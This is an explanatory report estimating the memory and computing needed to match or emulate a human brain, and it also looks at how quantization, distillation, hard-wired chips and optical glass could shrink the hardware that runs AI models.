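The brain-sized workload has 10¹⁴ stored values and 10¹⁵ operations per second, but researchers disagree about both numbers by factors of a thousand or more. A gaming computer could meet the lowest estimates, while the highest serious ones would require hardware that fills a gigawatt site. Much of the disagreement is about what the machine has to do. Doing a person's mental work may take far less hardware than copying a particular brain, connection by connection.

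### Counting spikes

Neurons signal one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike passes through synapses, the connections to other neurons, and makes those neurons more or less likely to spike. Each synapse has a strength that changes as the brain learns, much like a parameter in an AI model.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and looked for a speed that would be enough for any mental task a brain can perform. The method he trusts most counts spikes:

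FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × operations per spike at each synapse

The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and a neuron fires about 0.1 to 1 times a second on average. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 operations for each spike that reaches a synapse, with the higher figures in case synapses do something more complicated. This gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Working out when each of the 10¹¹ neurons should fire takes another 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s in total. He thinks learning probably fits within this range too, though he is less sure.

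Another method takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do and scales up the computing power needed for that job to the whole brain. Moravec based his forecasts on the retina, which he assumed detects edges and motion, and estimated that a program could do this with 10⁹ calculations per second. But the retina also adapts to changes in light and anticipates movement, and neural networks that predict its output more accurately need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The whole brain is 1,000 to 1,000,000 times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, synapses or energy use.

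The same approach can be applied to the visual cortex. A program that sorts photographs into a thousand categories needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to handle ten images a second, roughly the human rate. Carlsmith guessed that people use about 1 per cent of the visual cortex for this task, and that a program would need 100 times as much computing to match them fully. Those guesses, which he calls "very made-up", lead to an estimate of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

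| Method | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Counting spikes | 10¹³–10¹⁷ |
| Retina, edges and motion only | 10¹²–10¹⁵ |
| Retina, neural network models | 10¹⁶–10²⁰ |
| Visual cortex, all assumptions | 10¹³–3×10¹⁷ |
| Communication between neurons | 10¹⁶–3×10¹⁷ |
| Energy | At most 10¹⁹–10²¹ |

The communication row assumes that a brain has the same ratio of arithmetic to signalling as a supercomputer. The energy row starts from the Landauer limit, under which a computer running on the brain's 20 watts could erase at most 7×10²¹ bits a second. That allows about 10²¹ 8-bit operations a second, or 10¹⁹ with ordinary multiplier circuits. A brain could in principle exceed these rates by erasing fewer bits per operation.

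Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. He left out memory and the speed of reading it, which affect the size of the machine more than processing speed does.

Current AI models are a more direct comparison. The reference language model uses 4×10¹³ FLOP/s to write 20 tokens a second, near the bottom of Carlsmith's range, and needs only 1 terabyte of memory. Models of about this size already write code and solve mathematics problems better than most people. But their parameters normally stay fixed while they run, whereas a brain keeps learning, so a complete replacement for a person might need more hardware.

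### How much detail would an emulation need?

A brain emulation has to reproduce whatever in the brain affects behaviour, and nobody knows how much detail that takes. In 2008 Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, estimated the hardware needed for several possible levels of detail.

| Level of detail | What the computer keeps track of | Memory | FLOP/s |
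|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10¹³ connections between 10⁸ groups | 50 TB | 10¹⁵ |
| Spiking neurons | 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses | 8,000 TB | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrical activity within neurons | 10 variables in each of 10¹⁵ segments | 10,000 TB | 10²² |
| Metabolism | 100 chemicals in each of 10¹⁶ compartments | 10⁶ TB | 10²⁵ |
| Proteins | 1,000 chemicals in each of 10¹⁶ compartments | 10⁷ TB | 10²⁶ |
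| Single molecules | 10²⁵ molecules | 3×10¹⁴ TB | 10⁴³ |

Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of the arithmetic needed at the spiking level is higher than Carlsmith's, even though both describe the same kind of network. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that the computer updates the network a thousand times a second, whether or not any spikes arrive. Carlsmith counted only arriving spikes, at most about one per synapse per second.

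The memory figure is high because they allowed 8 bytes per synapse, half of them to record which neurons it connects. They expected $1 million to buy that much memory by 2019, but it would still cost tens of millions of dollars today.

Estimates of human memory vary even more than estimates of processing speed. In 1986, the psychologist Thomas Landauer (not the Landauer of the physical limit) concluded from experiments that people retain about 2 bits a second, or less than 200 megabytes in a lifetime. The mathematician John von Neumann assumed that the brain stores every impulse it ever receives, which would take 10²⁰ bits, or more than 10 million terabytes. Theoretical studies have suggested that a single synapse can store between a quarter of a bit and 5 bits. At 1 bit per synapse, 10¹⁴ synapses would hold 12.5 terabytes.

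### The case for a gaming computer

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) estimated a 75 per cent chance that one gaming computer with an NVIDIA RTX 4090 graphics card could run, at human speed, an AI as capable as von Neumann at inventing new science. This assumed that researchers had already spent a few years making the AI efficient. He gave an 85 per cent chance that a gaming computer from 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or faster.

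Byrnes started with Carlsmith's spike count and reduced it. He preferred 10¹⁴ synapses to 10¹⁵, because many neurons have far fewer connections than the large cells of the cortex, and he allowed one operation per spike at each synapse. That gives at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, slightly more than the card's 8.3×10¹³. He thought the true requirement was much lower, because programmers would implement the brain's method directly instead of simulating its cells. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few clock cycles, but it would take vastly longer if it had to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator.

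His memory estimate is more surprising, at about 10 gigabytes for the whole cortex, or a thousandth of a bit per synapse. He guessed that about a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of knowledge found in language models, such as vocabulary and facts, and that this knowledge would compress to about 10¹⁰ bits. He then multiplied by ten to cover the whole cortex. As a check, he calculated that a person who permanently stored 100 bits a second for 25 years would accumulate about the same amount. The card could read all 10 gigabytes 100 times a second.

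In June 2024 Byrnes corrected two parts of this argument. A reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised 9,000 books almost word for word, so Byrnes raised his limit to 100 gigabytes. He also admitted that he had confused the information a brain uses with the capacity it needs for learning. A learner may have to keep track of a huge number of weak hypotheses, nearly all of them false, until it has the evidence to identify the few worth keeping.

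He left his probabilities unchanged, but the first correction weakens the case for that card. It has 24 gigabytes of memory, so most of the 100 gigabytes would have to sit in the computer's slower DRAM. Byrnes answers that most memories are dormant at any moment, so the machine would rarely need to read them. A single Rubin processor would avoid this problem because it could hold all 100 gigabytes in a third of its HBM and read them 220 times a second.

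Other guesses are both much lower and much higher than Byrnes's. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has said he wouldn't be surprised if humans could eventually find a way to fit such an AI on a home computer from 1995. When Byrnes wrote, the median forecast of 108 people on the prediction site Metaculus was 3×10¹⁷ FLOP/s, thousands of times what the card can do.

### The case for a larger machine

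Jake Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, accepted Byrnes's figure of 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per second but replied that a graphics card couldn't perform that many. The card reaches its advertised speed by multiplying large blocks of numbers, which lets it use each parameter many times after reading it once. Most possible connections in a brain don't exist, so a program that treated the cortex as solid blocks would mostly multiply by zero and would need about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A program that fetched only the synapses it needed would use each one once and have to read about 10¹⁴ bytes a second, which would take 100 of the cards.

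Five Rubin processors can read that fast. But 100 of the older cards hold only 2.4 terabytes in total, and storing one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses would take more than 4,000 of them. Unless the synapse data compresses well, memory capacity is a harder constraint than Cannell's count of cards suggests.

Cannell doubts that the brain's synapses could be compressed without a penalty. He argued that a compact store of information usually takes more work to use, because the computer has to go through more of it for each answer. On this view, the brain has so many synapses because a large, sparse network needs fewer operations than a small, dense one. Byrnes objected that the brain should then think with fewer operations than a language model. He estimated instead that GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, used about a tenth as many operations for one step as the language areas of the cortex use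 for one thought. Cannell's figures for the two were roughly equal.

Cannell estimates that the brain's language areas learn from at least a hundred times less text and speech than GPT-3 did. If the surplus synapses make this possible, a machine that learns as people do might need tens or hundreds of terabytes, even though a trained language model fits in one terabyte.

A reader who designs AI hardware made a simpler version of the argument from synapse counts. He multiplied 68 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and one byte per connection to get 68 terabytes, and concluded that a brain would need 960 of NVIDIA's A100 processors, almost entirely to supply the memory. Fewer than 240 Rubin processors could hold the same data. The upper estimate of 10¹⁵ synapses would require 10¹⁵ parameters, or 1,000 terabytes.

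More detailed models of neurons require more arithmetic as well. The researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) argued for 1,000 operations per synapse per second, or 10¹⁷ in total. Carlsmith also discusses a study that trained an artificial neural network to imitate a single neuron of the cortex. The network was so large that copying every neuron this way might take 10²¹ FLOP/s. Another method might need less computation, but nobody can yet record all of a living neuron's inputs and outputs to find out.

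### Is the brain close to the limits of physics?

Cannell also thinks that engineers will struggle to improve on the brain's hardware. In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), he argued that the brain does about as well as any conventional computer could with the same energy, size and experience. A computer uses most of its energy to move signals, and he calculated the minimum energy needed for each nanometre that a bit travels along a wire. He thinks the brain's fibres come close to that minimum.

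Critics replied that the minimum isn't a law of physics, because electrical cables and optical fibres already carry bits over long distances using much less energy. Byrnes had a similar objection to the idea that evolution must have brought neurons close to the Landauer limit. A nerve fibre uses energy to pump ions along its whole length, although moving a bit erases no information. A typical spike in the cortex releases 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ times kT, the energy scale of the Landauer limit, and he found it hard to believe that each spike does millions of operations' worth of unavoidable work.

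A rough calculation supports the critics on physics and Cannell on present engineering. If synapses receive 10¹⁴ spikes every second, the brain's 20 watts come to 0.2 picojoules per spike received, about 70 million times the Landauer limit. Rubin uses 0.13 picojoules for an 8-bit operation, slightly less than the brain uses per spike received, but it uses 24 picojoules to read the parameter from HBM. The brain doesn't need this separate read because each synapse both stores its strength and applies it.

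Even if a computer were much less efficient than the brain, its owner might not mind. Byrnes calculated that electricity for a computer using 20 kilowatts, 1,000 times as much power as the brain, would cost about $2 an hour. The computer would need much more space for cooling than a brain does, but still less than one present-day rack.

### What brain simulations have needed

Simulations of brain tissue show how much hardware it takes to run networks of simulated neurons, although none of these simulations can think. Researchers usually know only the statistics of the wiring, so they fill in the individual connections at random.

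| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Machine | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | 10¹⁵ | 27 processors | Over 4 million times slower than life |
| K computer | 1.86 billion | 11 trillion | 82,944 nodes | 2,482 times slower |
| Macaque visual areas, 2025 | 4.1 million | 24 billion | 32 GPUs | 15 times slower |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | 145,728 nodes | 32 times slower |
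| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes | Not stated |
| Hala Point, 2024 (capacity) | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | 1,152 chips | Up to 20 times faster |

Eugene Izhikevich's simulation was the first with as many neurons as a human brain. Storing its synapses would have taken 10,000 terabytes, so the program regenerated each connection as needed, and one second of brain activity took 50 days to simulate. The K computer, a Japanese supercomputer, stored its connections but still took 41 minutes to simulate one second of activity in about 2 per cent as many neurons, according to *Digital Twin Brain* (2023).

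The mouse simulation has far fewer neurons but much more detail. The Allen Institute (2025) and Japanese partners modelled 86 connected brain regions, dividing each neuron into hundreds of segments with their own electrical activity. GeekWire (2025) reported that simulating one second of brain activity took 32 seconds on Fugaku, once the world's fastest supercomputer.

The run sustained an estimated 7.3×10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so running the simulation in real time would take about 2.3×10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A human brain has nearly 4,000 times as many synapses as the simulated cortex, which scales the requirement up to about 10²¹ FLOP/s. That is ten thousand times the top of Carlsmith's main range and within a factor of ten or so of Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for electrical activity. A more efficient program might need less, but the agreement with Sandberg and Bostrom's figure suggests that emulation at this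 level would require a very large installation.

Simpler neuron models make human-scale simulation possible today. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The program sustained 2.4×10¹⁶ FLOP/s, about 1 per cent of the nodes' peak speed. It needed at least 4,608 nodes to fit in memory. Together, these nodes have 2,650 terabytes of memory, or up to 27 bytes per synapse.

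Other software uses a similar amount of memory per synapse. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues ran a random network of 230 million neurons on 1,024 processors, with up to 25 bytes available per synapse (*Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, 2025). They project that JUPITER, a European supercomputer, could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about the scale of the human cortex.

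A brain simulation needs so many bytes because it must store which neurons each synapse connects, as well as the synapse's strength. In a language model, a parameter's position in a table shows which units it connects. A sparse network has no such table, so each connection must identify a neuron among 86 billion. That takes 37 bits, while the strength may take only 8. Feng and colleagues cut memory use to 22 per cent in a smaller test by regenerating random connections from a formula, as Izhikevich did. This method can't work for a copy of a real person, whose connections aren't random. The synapses in Feng and colleagues' simulation also never change, so the simulated brain can't learn.

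Neuromorphic computers put memory and processing side by side, as the brain does, to avoid spending time and energy on moving data. Intel's largest, Hala Point, is about the size of a microwave oven and uses at most 2.6 kilowatts. It has roughly 1 per cent of a human brain's neurons but only about 0.1 per cent of its synapses. Matching a brain with 100 trillion synapses would take about 780 of these machines, which would fill more than 100 racks and use up to about 2 megawatts. The chips store synapses in SRAM, which makes them much faster than a brain, but SRAM is the least dense kind of memory, so they hold far too few synapses.

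### From one processor to thousands of racks

The brain-sized workload fills five racks, which contain less than 0.3 litres of bare HBM, about a fifth of a brain's volume. The arithmetic needs only about 100 watts at Rubin's 10¹³ FLOP/J. The table shows how the size changes with the estimate.

| Estimate | Memory | FLOP/s | Power for arithmetic | Hardware to store the data | Hardware for the arithmetic |
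|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, corrected | 0.1 TB | 10¹⁴ | 10 W | 1 processor | 1 processor |
| Reference language model | 1 TB | 4×10¹³ | 4 W | 4 processors | 1 processor |
| Brain-sized workload | 100 TB | 10¹⁵ | 100 W | 5 racks | 1 processor |
| The same with its wiring | 560 TB | 10¹⁵ | 100 W | 28 racks | 1 processor |
| 10¹⁵ synapses, top of Carlsmith's range | 1,000 TB | 10¹⁷ | 10 kW | 49 racks | 6 processors |
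| Spiking neurons (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 8,000 TB | 10¹⁸ | 100 kW | 390 racks | 1 rack |
| Electrical activity within neurons | 10,000 TB | 10²² | 1 GW | 480 racks | 7,900 racks |

Memory determines the size in nearly every row, and arithmetic does so only when the machine has to simulate the inside of each neuron. At Supermicro's power allowance per rack, 7,900 racks would need about 2.5 gigawatts, twice the planned power of the Abilene site. Simulating metabolism, the next level, would need a thousand times as much, roughly two-thirds of the electricity the world generates.

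The last two rows also rest on optimistic assumptions about memory reads. A program that fetched every synapse in the spiking network a thousand times a second would need about 5,000 racks to read 8,000 terabytes that often. Simulators avoid this by reading only the synapses that spikes reach.

The same shortcut could shrink the brain-sized machine. A Rubin rack has up to 54 terabytes of slower memory besides its HBM, so two racks can hold nearly 150 terabytes in total. If spikes reach 10¹⁴ synapses a second instead of 10¹⁵, both kinds of memory together could probably deliver the data in time, and the machine would need two racks instead of five.

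The upper rows of the table are more likely for a machine that only has to match human abilities. Language models of about a terabyte already do much of what people do, without copying any synapses. A copy of a particular person would probably need at least the fourth row, and its size would depend on facts about neurons that nobody has established.

A mind running at half speed needs half the processing but just as much memory, as AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* points out, which limits the space saved by running a mind slowly. A slower mind can, however, use denser memory. The brain-sized workload's 100 terabytes would fit on 400 of Kioxia's flash chips, which could sit in a box the size of a desktop computer. The workload reads all its data ten times a second, but the chips take about half a minute for a single pass, so the mind would run 300 times slower than a person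 and take about ten months to live through one day.

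## Can better software or hard-wired chips shrink the machine a model needs?

The reference language model has a trillion parameters of 8 bits each and takes up 80 litres at the Rubin rack's density. Developers can reduce this volume by storing each parameter in fewer bits or by training a smaller model to do the same work. The model size needed for a given test score has fallen much faster than chips have become denser. A more drastic approach is to build one model permanently into a chip, which makes the model run much faster but has not so far made the hardware smaller.

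### Fewer bits, smaller copies and sleeping parameters

Developers usually train a model with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers and round its parameters to fewer bits afterwards. Microsoft's *Advances to low-bit quantization enable LLMs on edge devices* presents this rounding, called quantization, as a way to fit language models into phones, laptops and robots. Going from 16 bits to 8 usually has almost no effect on accuracy, but going to 4 bits can make a small model less accurate. Microsoft researchers found that a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged about 56 per cent on a set of standard tests at 16 bits and 51 or 52 per cent at 4 bits, depending on the rounding method.

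Microsoft's own model, whose 2 billion parameters can only be −1, 0 or 1, scored about 55 per cent and needed 0.4 gigabytes instead of 2.6. Microsoft trained it with those three values from the start, which gave it an advantage. At the same 1.6 bits per parameter, the reference model would need 200 gigabytes and fit in one Rubin processor. But the reference model is 500 times larger, and the method may not work as well at that size.

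Another approach is distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained small models on the outputs of R1, its reasoning model, and published their scores.

| Model | Parameters | Competition-style mathematics | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 671 billion | 97% | 72% |
| Distilled | 32 billion | 94% | 62% |
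| Distilled | 7 billion | 93% | 49% |
| Distilled | 1.5 billion | 84% | 34% |

The science test is multiple choice with four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and the smallest model did little better. It did surprisingly well at mathematics for a model with 1/450 as many parameters as R1.

Even the 32-billion-parameter copy saves mainly storage. R1 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so the copy does almost as much arithmetic. Like R1, most large models now have their parameters in groups called experts, and a small part of the model selects which experts to use for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss uses 4 of its 128 experts, and about 5 billion of its 120 billion parameters, for each token.

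Such a model is less capable per stored parameter than an ordinary one. By a common rule of thumb, it performs about as well as an ordinary model whose size is the geometric mean of its total and active parameter counts, here √(120 × 5) ≈ 24 billion. It would then need five times the storage of that ordinary model and a fifth of the reading. The rule is rough, and Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, cites research showing that models with experts can use memory more efficiently than ordinary ones.

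### How quickly have models shrunk?

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, tried to measure the trend across 29 open models. They trained six small reference models and used them to estimate how test scores grow with size. For any other model, they could then calculate how many parameters a reference model would need to match its scores. Dividing that number by the model's real parameter count gives its "capability density", ρ. The highest density at any time followed

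ln ρ = At + B,

where t is the date in days and A is about 0.007. Density therefore doubles every ln 2 ÷ 0.007 ≈ 99 days, or 3.3 months, which is a factor of 12 a year. TSMC's planned gain in transistor density is 6 per cent a year. In one example, a model with 2.4 billion parameters matched a 7-billion-parameter one released four months earlier.

Part of this gain comes from longer training. Xiao and colleagues assume that every reference model is trained on a trillion tokens, so a developer who trains on 15 trillion will get a higher density without any new technique. That saves space when the model runs, but the training takes more computing and brings diminishing returns. The scores also come from five public tests, whose questions can leak into training data. The largest reference model had only 0.8 billion parameters, so the estimates for big models extrapolate far beyond the reference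 data.

The trend can't continue for long. Five more years at that pace would fit the abilities of a trillion-parameter model into about 3 million parameters, fewer than the smallest reference model has. Li illustrates the law with a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter one from 2023 on a general knowledge test. That is a tenfold reduction in three years, but Li's figure of a doubling every 3.5 months would give a reduction of more than a thousandfold.

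### Skills compress and facts don't

Li's main criticism is that the law covers only some abilities. Reasoning and following instructions can take fewer parameters if a model learns a better method, but no method reduces the space needed to store an arbitrary fact. For example, the year a particular university opened takes about 9 bits to record, even when the possibilities are already limited to the last five centuries.

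To test this, Li assembled 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity. Some asked for founding years, and others asked for a little-known computer scientist's field and one real paper or system by that person. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 15 percentage points to a model's accuracy, but newer models did hardly better than older ones of the same size. Across 100 open models, accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the densing law would predict 1.29. Even at the top of Li's uncertainty range, the number of parameters needed for a given amount of factual knowledge would halve only every 14 months.

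Experiments suggest that a model can store 2 to 4 bits of factual information per parameter, so a trillion parameters could hold 250 to 500 gigabytes of facts. This also limits how far the parameters can be rounded. In the experiments that produced the lower figure, 8-bit parameters kept all the facts, but rounding to 4 bits reduced the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. Using only some of a model's experts for each token doesn't reduce the memory it needs, because the facts are spread across all of them. Li found that a model's total number of parameters predicts its knowledge better than the number it uses per token.

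A small model can look facts up instead. The facts could be stored in flash as ordinary text. Flash is slow to read, but that would matter much less than it does for parameters, because each question requires only a few pages. According to research that Li cites, models that can't recall obscure facts often answer correctly when they can search. They still need enough background knowledge to recognise what to search for.

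### How far behind is a home computer?

A $2,000 graphics card from 2025 has 32 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 50 billion 4-bit parameters and a small cache. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best models that fit on such a card matched the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The lag was probably longer in everyday use, because developers often tune small models to do well on tests.

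In 2026, the largest open model in Li's sample had 1.6 trillion parameters, 32 times as many as the card can hold. A model on the card would need five doublings of density to match it. That would take 16 or 17 months at the densing law's pace, but matching the larger model's stored facts would take nearly six years even at the fastest rate consistent with Li's data. Chen and colleagues still list building compact models that rival the leading ones among the major challenges for the coming decade.

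### Twelve orders of magnitude

A rough note published by Forethought in March 2025 gives the largest estimate of what software could still gain, about 12 orders of magnitude. It estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ operations, if the brain performs 10¹⁵ a second for 30 years. It assumes that training GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would take 10²⁹, or 5 orders of magnitude more. Forethought then adds another 4 to 10 because the brain is not the best possible learner. People spend little of their lives studying, often from poor material, and evolution found the brain's methods by blind search. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with 12 in the middle.

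More than half of that total is an untested judgement about how much better than a brain a learner could be. The rest depends on a guess that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ operations, which would occupy about 900,000 Rubin processors for six months. If the true figure were 10²⁷, the gap would be 3 orders of magnitude instead of 5. Forethought also assumes that an operation in a computer is as useful as one in a brain. Carlsmith's range for the brain's speed alone could move the result by two orders of magnitude in either direction.

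Taken literally, the estimate of twelve orders of magnitude would reduce 10²⁹ operations to 10¹⁷. At 6 operations per parameter for each token, that is enough to train a trillion-parameter model on about 17,000 tokens, the length of a long short story. A text that short could not contain hundreds of gigabytes of facts, so the estimate applies at best to skills.

It also concerns training, so it is weak evidence about the size of the machine that runs the finished model. A developer who trains the same model on a tenth of the text cuts the computing by 90 per cent, but the model needs as much memory as before. The brain, Forethought's example of an efficient learner, may store 100 times as many values as the reference language model. If Cannell is right that the extra synapses let the brain learn from so little, more efficient training could even require a larger machine.

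### A model built into a chip

Quantization and distillation leave the parameters in memory that the processor has to read. Taalas, a start-up in Toronto, builds them into the chip during manufacturing. Its first chip, the HC1 (February 2026), contains a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) quotes the company's co-founder Ljubisa Bajic as saying that a single transistor stores four bits and does the multiplication that goes with them, but he has not disclosed how. Ordinary SRAM on the same chip holds the users' caches.

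The chip generates 17,000 tokens a second for one user. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic says this is nearly ten times faster than the best existing system, at a tenth of the power. Taalas ran the tests itself. To fit the model on the chip, the company stored each parameter in 3 or 6 bits, and Bajic concedes this lowered the quality of the answers. The second generation will use 4 bits.

The finished chip holds 8 billion parameters on 815 square millimetres, or 0.03 to 0.06 gigabits per square millimetre. That is about a tenth of the density of DRAM, although Bajic also claims "DRAM-level density". A trillion parameters would need 125 of these chips, or 50 of the next generation, which Taalas expects to hold 20 billion each. Ten cards go into a 2.5-kilowatt server, so the 50 would fill five servers. Two Rubin processors, half of one tray, can hold a trillion parameters at 4 bits.

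The HC1's advantage is speed. One chip could give 850 people 20 tokens a second each, provided their caches fit. It also saves energy when there is only one user. At 200 watts, it uses about 12 millijoules per token, while a Rubin processor would use nearly 100 to read 8 billion 4-bit parameters from HBM. But a Rubin processor can share each read among hundreds of users, and the arithmetic for one token takes less than 2 millijoules at its 8-bit efficiency. A busy data centre might therefore save little or no energy with the HC1, although TSMC made the chip in a much older process than Rubin's, and a newer version would be more efficient.

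AMD, one of NVIDIA's main competitors, announced in August that it would acquire Taalas and combine Taalas's technology with its own processors (AMD, 2026). *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026), from the Russian news site iXBT, reported in November that the purchase was complete and that the price could reach $2.9 billion. AMD has not said which products will use the technology or when.

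### Parameters in the wiring

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, describe a way to store the parameters in a chip's metal wires. They designed it for gpt-oss. An artificial neuron in that model multiplies each of 2,880 inputs by a parameter and adds up the results. But a 4-bit parameter can have only 16 values, so many inputs share the same one, and

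ax₁ + ax₂ + ax₃ + … = a(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + …).

The chip can therefore add all the inputs that share a parameter value and multiply each sum once, which takes 16 multipliers instead of 2,880. The destination of each wire determines the parameter for that input.

Putting the parameters in the upper layers of wiring also makes the chips affordable. Building them into the transistors would take 176,000 square millimetres of silicon, spread over more than 200 different chips. The masks, the patterned plates that lithography machines print from, would cost about $6 billion. With the parameters in the wiring, the model fits on 16 chips totalling 13,232 square millimetres, and the chips can share 60 of their 70 masks. Liu and colleagues estimate a cost of $184 million for the first machine and $44 million for each new set of parameters.

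The hard-wired machine is predicted to produce 250,000 tokens a second while using 6.9 kilowatts, in a box four slots high. It would produce 1,047 times as many tokens per joule as an H100. The design has passed the usual layout checks, but nobody has manufactured it, and the comparison is much too favourable to it. The comparison uses a speed of only 45 tokens a second for the H100, whose memory is fast enough to read 5 billion 4-bit parameters more than 1,300 times a second. At 1,300 tokens a second, the hard-wired machine's advantage would shrink to about 35 times. That H100 speed is for a single user, whereas the hard-wired machine can work on 216 conversations at a time. Serving many users at once on the H100 would reduce the advantage further.

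It could still save a lot of space. Matching its output would take about 190 H100s at 1,300 tokens a second each. Liu and colleagues allow one rack slot for each H100, so the H100s would fill about four racks, while the hard-wired machine takes up a tenth of one. But this comparison applies to a machine that serves many users at once. For one user, storage matters most, and both hard-wired designs store only about as much per square millimetre as SRAM does.

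| Where the parameters sit | Density | Area for a trillion 4-bit parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Flash (Kioxia) | 37.6 Gb/mm² | 1.1 cm² |
| HBM4 | 2.5 Gb/mm² of footprint | 16 cm² |
| SRAM (TSMC N2) | 0.038 Gb/mm² | 1,050 cm² |
| HC1 | 0.03–0.06 Gb/mm² | 1,020 cm² |
| Liu and colleagues' design | 0.036 Gb/mm² | 1,100 cm² |

The last two rows include the circuits that do the arithmetic, while the first three provide only storage.

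### What hard-wiring can't remove

A hard-wired model still needs writable memory, because every conversation produces a new cache. In Liu and colleagues' design, the fixed parameters account for only 77 of the 308 watts each chip uses. The on-chip cache, the connection to HBM and the links between chips use nearly two-thirds of the power.

Aifer and colleagues give the general rule for specialised chips, known as Amdahl's law. If a chip can take over a fraction x of the work, the gain is at most 1/(1 − x), however fast the chip is. When the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 serves 32 users with long conversations, parameters take up about 370 of the 881 gigabytes in memory, or 42 per cent. Hard-wiring them could therefore reduce the data that the machine stores and reads by a factor of at most 1.7, though the reduction would be far larger for short conversations.

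The other drawback is that nobody can change the model on a finished chip. Taalas can put a new model into production by altering two layers of metal, but The Next Platform reports that this takes two months. Customers can adjust the HC1's behaviour with a small set of extra parameters in SRAM, but its 8 billion hard-wired parameters are fixed. If ability per parameter keeps doubling every 3.3 months, a year-old chip will use 12 times as much silicon as a new design of equal ability. Hard-wiring therefore makes more sense if software progress slows.

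The restriction would be worse for a brain emulation, because each person's brain would need its own masks, and the copy could not form lasting memories unless much of it remained writable. Storing 10¹⁴ synapses with 4-bit strengths at the density of Liu and colleagues' design would also take 11 square metres of silicon.

### A block of patterned glass

Wright and colleagues go further by proposing that a material do the calculation. In their main example of a "physical foundation model", a laser sends the input as pulses of light through a block of glass. Tiny variations in the glass bend and scatter the light, and a detector at the far end measures the result. Each variation acts as a parameter. At high intensity, the light changes how the glass bends it, which provides the nonlinear steps that a neural network needs.

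A parameter takes up about one cubic wavelength, measured inside the glass. For P parameters, the volume is

V = P × (λ/n)³,

where λ is the wavelength in a vacuum, 1.55 micrometres, and n is the refractive index of the glass, 1.5. Each parameter then needs (1.55 ÷ 1.5)³ ≈ 1.1 cubic micrometres.

| Parameters | Volume of glass | Proposed shape | Energy per pass | Time per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
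| 10¹² | 1.1 cm³ | 1 mm wide, 1 m long | 0.1 millijoules | 0.1 microseconds |
| 10¹⁵ | 1.1 litres | 1 cm wide, 10 m long | 1 millijoule | 1 microsecond |

The larger block would hold ten times as many parameters as the lower estimate of the brain's synapse count, in slightly less than a brain's volume. Glass would hold about 2.5 times as many 8-bit parameters per cubic centimetre as an HBM stack, but only a hundredth as many as bare flash chips. Unlike the glass, however, flash can't use all its parameters within a microsecond.

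Wright and colleagues' volumes also leave out the lasers, light-shaping devices and detectors, which they expect would make the machine too large to carry. They think their cost estimates for this equipment could be off by more than a factor of ten. In principle, light could also do the computations that a language model performs with its cache, but they have no design for that.

Nobody has built such a block, and it's unclear how anyone would train one. The designer would have to simulate light passing through a trillion patterned cells repeatedly, and the real glass would still differ from the simulation. Wright and colleagues suggest correcting the differences with a small digital network at either end. Making the glass at a million cells a second would take 12 days for the smaller block and 32 years for the larger one.

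## Would denser hardware make AI installations smaller?

By Epoch AI's count, the largest AI data centre in August 2024 had the computing capacity of about 80,000 H100 processors. The largest in November 2026 had the capacity of 1.5 million, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Chips became much more efficient in those two years, and their owners used the gains to do more computing at bigger sites.

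### Why better chips have meant bigger sites

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing used to train leading language models | 5 times |
| Computing capacity of the largest site | 3.3 times |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold | 2.5 times |
| Energy efficiency of leading AI chips | 1.4 times |
| Transistor density in TSMC's plans | 1.06 times |

A site's power rises with its computing capacity and falls with the efficiency of its chips, so

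growth in power = growth in capacity ÷ growth in efficiency = 3.3 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 2.3 times a year.

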